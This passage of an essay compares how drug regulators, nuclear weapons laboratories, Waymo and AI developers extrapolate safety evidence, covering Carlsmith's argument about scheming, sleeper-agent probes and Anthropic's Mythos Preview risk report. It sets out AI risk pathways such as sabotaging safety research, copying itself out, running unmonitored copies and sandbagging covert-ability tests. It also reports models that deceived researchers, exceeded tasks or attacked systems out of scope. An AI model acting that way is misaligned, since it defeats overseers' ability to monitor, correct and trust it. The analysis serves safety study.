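The children's trial alone does not establish whether the drug works, but giving the adult evidence even a tenth of its full weight settles the question. The right weight has to come from knowledge of the disease and the drug, not from the two trials.

Regulators long considered it unacceptable to extrapolate safety from adults to children. The guideline now allows it in some cases, but EMA warns that children can suffer harms that adults cannot. Corticosteroids, for example, can slow a child's growth, an effect that would not appear in any number of adult patients. Companies can check for such harms by following the children who take the drug. For anthrax and plague, where there may be no patients to follow, the guideline allows the case for similarity between adults and children to rest on laboratory and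 animal data alone.

### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons with nuclear explosions in 1992, but its weapons laboratories must still assess every year whether the stockpile is safe and would work. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) explains that parts of a warhead reach such extreme temperatures and pressures that nobody can test them outside a nuclear explosion.

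In late 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions, as *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discusses. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) described the US moratorium as still holding in September 2026. That month NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for the stockpile, reported an underground blast that used chemical explosives.

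The laboratories' method is called quantification of margins and uncertainties. Goodwin and Juzaitis (2006), in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, describe how experts divide the explosion into stages and list the ways each could fail. At each stage, some physical quantity has to reach a certain level for the next stage to work. The experts then compare two figures:

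- The margin, M, is the difference between the lowest level they expect in normal operation and the level required.
- The uncertainty, U, is how far the actual level might fall below their estimate, plus how far the true requirement might be above theirs.

The ratio M/U must be well above 1. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, illustrate the idea with a petrol engine, in which the spark must be strong enough to ignite the fuel. Suppose the weakest normal spark has an estimated energy of 50 millijoules and ignition needs an estimated 20. The spark might be 6 millijoules weaker than estimated, and the fuel might need 4 more. Then

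M = 50 − 20 = 30

U = 6 + 4 = 10

M/U = 3

Even in the worst credible case, a spark of 44 millijoules meets a requirement of 24. If engineers treated the two errors as independent, they could combine them as √(6² + 4²), or about 7.2, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty would rise to 4.2. GAO found that Livermore and Los Alamos, the two laboratories that design the nuclear parts, combined uncertainties differently, so their ratios might not be comparable.

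The chance of failure implied by the ratio also depends on the assumed tail of the distribution. If 10 millijoules is the standard deviation of a normal distribution, a ratio of 3 leaves about a 0.13% chance of failure. If it is the half-width of a Lorentzian distribution, which has much heavier tails, the chance is about 10%. Eardley and colleagues point out that data on the nuclear parts are too scarce to establish the true shape, so experts estimate it from simulations and judgement.

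A single failure probability also doesn't show whether faults occur independently or affect every copy of a design at once. The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology* compares a design in which 10% of the weapons are faulty with one that has a 10% chance that every weapon is faulty. Using two weapons raises the chance that at least one works from 90% to 99% for the first design, but leaves it at 90% for the second. Copies of an AI model are like the second design, since a flaw in the model's training affects all of them.

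The main reason to trust the experts is their record. Eardley and colleagues estimated from informal discussions with laboratory staff that about 24 of nearly 1,200 past US tests (2%) had surprised their planners. They recommended that an independent historian make a proper count. Even this rough figure is valuable, because it measures how often people who thought they understood the mechanism were wrong.

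Quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) is most convincing for an ageing weapon that has changed only slightly since its design was last tested, because the test record applies best to weapons like those already tested. The National Research Council's *QMU and the RRW Program* concludes that the weapons laboratories could certify a new design without a nuclear test only if it were close to tested designs, preferably between two of them, with ratios of margin to uncertainty above about 3. But the laboratories had no agreed measure of closeness, and a change that increases one margin can reduce another. The Council still judged the method sound, but noted that the laboratories had not finished identifying the points at which a weapon could fail.

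### From safe to dangerous inputs

Research on language models faces similar problems. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, suggests that many of its difficulties are really questions about the limits of extrapolation. Carlsmith's plan for making AI systems safe on dangerous inputs, which developers cannot test, can be stated as an argument with four premises:

1. The system follows its instructions on safe inputs, and evaluators can tell that it does.
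2. It is not faking this behaviour to mislead them about what it will do later.
3. Developers have studied comparable transitions between sets of safe inputs, and can rule out anything else that would make the system stop following instructions on dangerous ones.
4. Its instructions forbid it to seize power.

If all four are true, the system will refuse a real opportunity to take control. Carlsmith presents this as a way to divide the problem and does not claim to have solved it.

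**Following instructions.** Current models do not follow instructions reliably even in simulations, where GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked outside projects that researchers had explicitly ruled out of scope. Developers can train a model on each failure they find, but Carlsmith warns that fixing one may cause another elsewhere. Weaker AI systems that developers already trust could help evaluate work that people cannot judge, but Carlsmith doubts this will work across a large gap in ability. He asks whether even a giant team of ordinary crowd workers could evaluate research in string theory.

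This premise may not have to be perfectly true, since a system that sometimes cheats on its tasks might still refuse to seize power. Investigators of the Mythos 5 incidents found no sign of aims beyond the exercise, which is consistent with this.

Carlsmith considers ruling out faking the hardest part, because a schemer would try to behave exactly as a safe system does. Researchers can study the ingredients of scheming separately, or build schemers deliberately, much as Anthropic built saboteurs to test its audits. They can also offer fake opportunities to seize power, but a system cleverer than its testers may recognise these and wait for a real one.

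Even a good detector has to be used carefully. Suppose half of all training runs produce a schemer, and a detector catches 90% of schemers and never flags a safe model. A developer who discards each flagged model and trains a new one until one passes will end up with a schemer about 9% of the time. If 95% of runs produce schemers, this rises to about 66%. Continuing to train a flagged model until it passes is riskier, because the model may learn to evade the detector, in which case the 90% figure would no longer apply.

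**Comparable transitions.** Carlsmith gives an example in which this premise is easy to accept. Developers train an AI system not to press a button that would give it more computing power, which would help with almost any task. The system has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins American football team. The developers leave fans of several other teams out of training, and find that the system still doesn't press the button when it first meets them. If the system is not deceiving the developers, they can be confident that it will behave the same way with Dolphins fans.

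This inference is strong because there is no reason for a person's favourite team to affect the temptation to press the button. A real opportunity to seize power, by contrast, does change the temptation. In his Austin talk, Carlsmith compared an AI system to an office worker who could embezzle money. Security and the law help to keep the worker honest, but they matter less if the worker could get away with taking the money. Studying the worker in a well-guarded office would provide little evidence about what the worker would do then.

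Developers face the extrapolator's circle again here, because to choose safe transitions that are comparable, they need to know what will change when the opportunity becomes real, which is what they are trying to find out. Carlsmith is not sure there is any principled way around this, and thinks some "stepping into the unknown" may be unavoidable. Unlike weapons designers, who can stay between designs they have tested, AI developers have no tested case from after the transition.

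Carlsmith points out that handing such power to a human would raise the same doubts. Developers can test an AI system far more thoroughly than anyone could test a person, so he thinks it may not be very hard for them to become more confident that a system of roughly human ability would refuse than that a human would. The comparison is reasonable, but he accepts that the system's actual safety is what matters in the end, and a human might not be safe either.

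Carlsmith expects giving clear instructions to be comparatively easy, because sabotage and attempts to take over the world would plainly violate most reasonable instructions. It is less clear whether lesser misconduct would, and Astra attacked far less often once a single added sentence specified what was out of scope.

In the follow-up essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that a system could be safe without human-like values, but concedes that this gives no additional reassurance about faking.

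### What interpretability adds

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could support the premises about faking and comparable transitions. If researchers could find the process that makes a model behave well, they could ask whether it would still operate when the model had a real opportunity to do harm.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested a limited version of this idea in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). They used models that an Anthropic team including MacDiarmid had earlier trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared, so ordinary tests without the trigger would not have revealed the problem. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

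MacDiarmid's team recorded a model's activations for a "yes" and a "no" answer to the question of whether it was doing something dangerous. The difference between the two sets of activations gave them a direction, and they used a simple measurement, called a probe, of how far the model's activations on new prompts lay along it. They built the probe without any example of the trigger or the bad code. Given one prompt on which the model would misbehave and one on which it would not, the best probes gave the dangerous prompt the higher score more than 99% of the time.

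This result is impressive for a method that needs no examples of the hidden behaviour, but it has important limits. Researchers had deliberately put the behaviour in the model, which may have left an unusually clear signal that would be absent in a model that developed scheming naturally. The probe also read activations while the trigger was present, so it could raise an alarm when a dangerous opportunity arose, but it could not predict from safe inputs alone what the model would do.

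False alarms are the other problem. Suppose a probe catches 99% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. If the model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, the probe will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real case. A developer could justify stopping to check every alarm only in a few especially risky settings.

Later work has revealed some behaviour that ordinary tests missed. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed its recognition of tests. Carlsmith hopes that better tools of this kind could make a model mistake a fake opportunity for a real one, but does not think developers can count on it. Anthropic's search of Mythos 5's activations for unstated doubts was inconclusive, even though the company had full access to the model and knew exactly what the model had done. Predicting what a model would do in a situation it has never encountered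 is harder than examining an action it has already taken.

A prediction of that kind would need something closer to a complete account of how the model makes decisions, because any unexplained part could contain the exception. Carlsmith thinks current methods are very far from this, though he expects AI systems to speed up the research. He also suggests that there may be no such account that people could understand, since a superhuman system may think in concepts humans lack.

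Interpretability researchers could still build a record like that of the weapons designers. They would use a model's internal workings to predict how it will behave in safe situations that nobody has yet run, publish the predictions, and then count how many were wrong. An error rate of 2% would be good evidence that they understood the model in situations of that kind. Whether this evidence applied to a real opportunity for the model to cause harm would still depend on how closely that opportunity resembled the tested situations. AI researchers, like the weapons laboratories, have no agreed way to measure that resemblance.

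## Combining the evidence in a safety case

Car companies, drug regulators and AI developers, like the weapons laboratories, have to reach a single decision from several kinds of imperfect evidence. A safety case is one way to record their reasoning.

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is what the developer wants to establish, for example that a car is acceptably safe on the streets of Phoenix. The developer divides it into narrower claims, supports each with evidence such as test results, and uses the argument to explain why the evidence supports the claim. Several industries adopted safety cases after disasters. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), which describes Waymo's approach, cites the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform, where explosions and fire killed 167 people in 1988.

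The main American standard for driverless vehicles is UL 4600, published in April 2020. It sets criteria for judging a company's argument that its vehicles are safe. Its 281 pages do not prescribe a technology or a test, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL 4600, says the safety case for a fleet will address thousands of questions, such as what happens if mud covers a sensor or a pedestrian steps into the road. For each one, the company describes how the vehicle responds, what timing it has assumed, what evidence supports the response and what risk remains. A bill in the US Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require a safety case for driverless trucks that cross state lines.

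### Recording the premise behind each test

Waymo organises its safety case around its test methods. For each method, it claims that the pass mark is reasonable and that there is credible evidence the car meets it. It sets out the supporting arguments in a table with columns for the evidence, its limitations and the rejected alternatives.

The premise that links a test to the target situation belongs partly to the second claim, because Waymo also assesses whether its evidence is representative. But it would be harder to overlook if every test had its own entry for this premise. Part of a safety case for a child who runs out from behind a parked car might look like this:

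| Evidence | Premise that links it to a real child | Reason to doubt the premise |
|---|---|---|
| The car brakes for a child-sized dummy on a track | The sensors and software respond to the dummy as they would to a child | Darkness or unusual clothing changes what the car detects |
| The software avoids most collisions in simulated emergencies | Simulated children move, and appear to the sensors, as real ones do | The software reacts differently to a recorded drive and a simulated copy of it |
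| The fleet has hit few pedestrians | Past driving included many hidden pedestrians, on similar streets and with similar software | The company has updated the software or started driving near more schools |

Each premise then becomes a claim that needs its own evidence. To support the first, engineers could compare how the software classifies the dummy with how it classifies children the fleet has recorded walking safely along the pavement. This could reveal that the dummy is unusually easy to detect, but it would not show how the car responds to a child running at full speed.

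### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo's overall claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", which leaves people to decide how much risk is reasonable. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that the company reviews before it approves new software. Some concern driving, such as predicted crash rates, obedience to traffic rules and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. Others concern cybersecurity or whether engineers have finished investigating known faults.

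No single criterion is enough for approval. Waymo does not combine the criteria into one figure for the remaining risk, because Favarò and colleagues consider this impossible at present. The specialists responsible for each method report to a committee of senior staff. The committee makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. One failed measure seldom determines the decision, although single events have sometimes blocked a release. The paper leaves out the numerical targets, so outsiders can examine the structure of the argument but cannot tell how strict the targets are.

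Judgement matters most for dangers that nobody has listed. One of the twelve criteria covers situations that could cause severe injuries. For unknown situations of this type, Waymo considers measures such as how often it still discovers new kinds. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a simple way to estimate what share of future emergencies will be of kinds not yet seen. If 1,000 recorded emergencies include 50 kinds that occurred only once, that share is about 5%. The estimate assumes that future driving resembles past driving, and it does not show how severe the unseen kinds will be.

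### The risk report for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI model. It examines whether Claude Mythos Preview might use its access inside an organisation to make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. It covers harm the model causes by acting on its own, but not honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people.

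Anthropic considers six ways this could happen:

- doing safety research badly on purpose, a little at a time
- sabotaging a few important experiments
- hiding weaknesses in code for later models to exploit
- corrupting the training data of later models
- copying itself to an outside computer
- running an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company

In each case, the model would have to attempt the harmful action and succeed. The two main claims are therefore that Mythos Preview is unlikely to try, and that monitoring and security would probably stop it or limit the damage if it did. Five lines of evidence support these claims.

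| Strand | Main finding | Weakness that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | Wide use revealed no sign of hidden harmful goals | Mythos Preview is a larger advance in ability than previous releases |
| Training records | No sign of unexpected goals, and the monitor reliably caught about 90% of the known kinds of cheating it was tested on | An error let the grading software see the model's private reasoning in about 8% of training episodes |
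| Tests of covert ability | The model rarely completed a secret task unnoticed | None of the tests directly matches the tasks in the six pathways |
| Alignment audit and internal use | No hidden goals, but occasional reckless attempts to get round obstacles | The audit may miss behaviour that occurs only rarely |
| Monitoring of internal use | Monitors caught most simulated attacks | They almost never caught the best attack devised by a human tester |

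The third strand is an inability argument, like those developers make about weapons skills. In one test, Mythos Preview secretly completed a side task in about 3.8% of runs in which it reasoned at length, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic concludes that the model could not reliably hide complicated plans from its monitors.

The audit's weakness showed up in an exercise in which Anthropic trained a model to start putting bugs in code only after using the same memory file across several sessions. The audit missed this model, although the monitoring system detected its sabotage. Anthropic's audits had caught the deliberately flawed models in all three earlier exercises.

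Anthropic judges the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", even though it calls the model its best-aligned so far. It attributes the higher risk to the model being more capable than earlier ones and having more access with less supervision. Anthropic compares this to an expert mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the expert for harder climbs.

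### Where the conclusion rests on judgement

Anthropic found no hidden goals in the model and gives three possible explanations: the model has none, it concealed them, or the assessment never created the conditions that would reveal them. The tests of covert ability are the main evidence against concealment. Anthropic's main evidence against the third explanation is its own staff's use of the model, which it believes "likely includes opportunities relevant to all our risk pathways".

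That belief is the premise linking the evidence to the target situation, and Anthropic states it openly. But Anthropic does not say how many such opportunities arose or how tempting they were, which matters more than the total amount of use.

The final step, combining the ratings into an overall conclusion, is also a judgement. Across the six pathways, Anthropic lists 21 factors that reduce the risk and rates 11 of them moderate, 10 weak and none strong. It has no formula for getting from these ratings to an overall risk of "very low". Conservative Bayesian inference could produce a number, but only if someone first stated and defended a probability for each belief. Experts may reasonably prefer words to a figure that looks more precise than it is. However, two readers could then accept every rating and still disagree about the conclusion.

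Small changes in wording can affect how well the evidence supports a claim. In the first version, dated 7 April, Anthropic wrote that it believed it had "an achievable path" to keeping risks low. Three days later it limited this statement to the kinds of misbehaviour it had already identified in Mythos Preview. The narrower claim is better supported because the evidence concerned one model. Anthropic also admitted to errors in training, monitoring and security that would be unacceptable for more capable models. Its later model, Mythos 5, broke into real systems that summer.

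### Tests that share a flaw

Two safety tests are more reassuring than one only if they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. The same is true of testing a drug on two animal species. Suppose a dangerous system has a 10% chance of passing each of two tests. If the tests' errors are independent, the system has a 10% × 10% = 1% chance of passing both.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance of a flaw that defeats both tests at once. Each test still misleads 10% of the time overall, so it must do so about 5.3% of the time when the flaw is absent. The chance that both mislead is then

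0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

This is about five times the figure for independent tests, and further tests with the same flaw barely reduce it.

| Number of tests | All mislead if errors are independent | All mislead if they share the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

A less accurate test of a different kind can help more. If a third test misleads 20% of the time but is unaffected by the flaw, the chance that all three mislead falls to about 1.1%.

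In a safety case for automated driving, simulator error is a flaw of this type. Waymo uses simulation to test emergency braking and to help predict crash rates. If simulated children are easier to detect than real ones, both results could be too favourable, so their agreement would not be reassuring. Waymo also assesses behaviour around pedestrians partly by reviewing events collected under its other criteria, so a good result there is not entirely new evidence. Track tests and the road record can provide evidence that does not depend on the simulator, because they use real sensors.

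Evaluation awareness could have the same effect on AI tests. A model that recognises artificial situations may pass a blackmail scenario, a sabotage scenario and a full audit because it recognises each one as a test. Anthropic's main protection against this is evidence from real work inside the company, where there is no test to recognise. That evidence resembles the third test in the calculation. But a model waiting for a rare opportunity could pass the audit because it recognised the test, and behave well at work because no suitable opportunity arose.

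Anthropic also suppressed the activations in Mythos Preview linked to recognising a test. The model then cooperated somewhat more often with harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little, which is some evidence against hidden misconduct. However, Anthropic did not use the technique in its most realistic audits and has no direct evidence that it would reliably expose a model that was hiding something.

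The two main claims in the Mythos Preview report rest partly on the same evidence. Anthropic expects both its audit and its monitors to catch a dangerous model, partly because Mythos Preview did poorly on tests of covert ability. If it had failed those tests on purpose, Anthropic would have overestimated both safeguards. The company thinks this unlikely, partly because scores on its secret-task tests rose in a plausible way from one model to the next. Still, a safety case should show when one result supports several claims, so that reviewers know how much of the case would be weakened if that result were wrong.

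### Acting before the evidence is complete

Regulators and companies often have to decide what to do about a system before they can establish that it is safe. They can limit its use, require further study or wait.

The FDA can approve a drug on a surrogate endpoint if the company then runs a trial to confirm the benefit. In 2011 it approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on these terms. The follow-up trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until April 2023. Requiring more evidence protects patients only if the regulator acts on the results. For anthrax drugs, the follow-up study may never happen because it requires an outbreak.

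Companies with driverless cars can expand gradually. Favarò and colleagues describe four limits that Waymo can set when it approves software: the driving conditions, the speed of the rollout, the total mileage and the share of that mileage in each city. A mileage limit caps the expected harm even when the crash rate is uncertain. If the evidence shows only that serious crashes happen less than once per million miles, a trial of 50,000 miles should cause fewer than 0.05 serious crashes on average. A fleet driving four million miles a week could average nearly four a week and still be consistent with that evidence.

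Gradual expansion also makes the linking premise easier to defend, because each new situation differs only a little from the last. Regulators can also reverse an expansion, as California did when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian.

AI developers have begun using similar measures. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI expanded its safety tests of GPT-6 Astra and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. It had also stopped some frontier training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted one on 28 August under new safety requirements.

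OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, later that month. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, which would have made these faults more dangerous.

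Shelving the model showed that safety tests can stop a commercial release. Because the tests had found misconduct, that decision was easier than it will be for a model that passes every test but may have detected that each one was a test.

Withholding a model from the public does little to reduce the dangers described in the Mythos Preview report, since all six pathways concern the model's use inside Anthropic. The company gave the model to its own staff before outside customers, and later acknowledged that it had not known then how risky the model was. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use. The decision about whether to use the model then comes earlier, but evaluators have no record of its real work to compare with their tests.

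Limited release also protects less well against a catastrophe than against car crashes, because a small trial keeps total harm low only when no single failure can cause great harm.

### Confirmation bias

A company usually writes a safety case because it wants to use the system. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Favarò and colleagues discuss her concerns that authors may assemble the case afterwards from favourable results, and that a tidy tree of separate claims can make the argument look stronger than it is.

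In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They had treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the danger.

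Waymo addresses this problem in part by including columns for limitations and rejected alternatives. It also assigns the writing to people who did not develop or run the test methods, and has another internal reviewer check it. It sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result. These precautions are sensible, but everyone involved works for Waymo.

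UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but the assessor can be an employee of the company. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by one of the standard's main contributors, adds that the assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and traceable. An assessor could therefore confirm that every claim has evidence attached without establishing that a simulated child resembles a real one. The company does not have to publish the safety case.

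Anthropic went further in one respect by letting an outsider attack its safeguards. A researcher from METR spent three weeks trying to get past the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Such an attack protects against bias better than a review of the document alone, because someone trying to defeat a safeguard may find a problem that its designers never thought to write down. Anthropic also planned to show some outside reviewers the passages it had removed from the public version.

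Developers could apply the same approach to the whole argument. Before testing begins, they could commission a separate team to build the best case that the system is unsafe, and agree on which results would stop the release. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic accepts that many findings could undermine its assessment of later models, but it does not list them. A published list would let outsiders check later results against criteria the company set before seeing those results.
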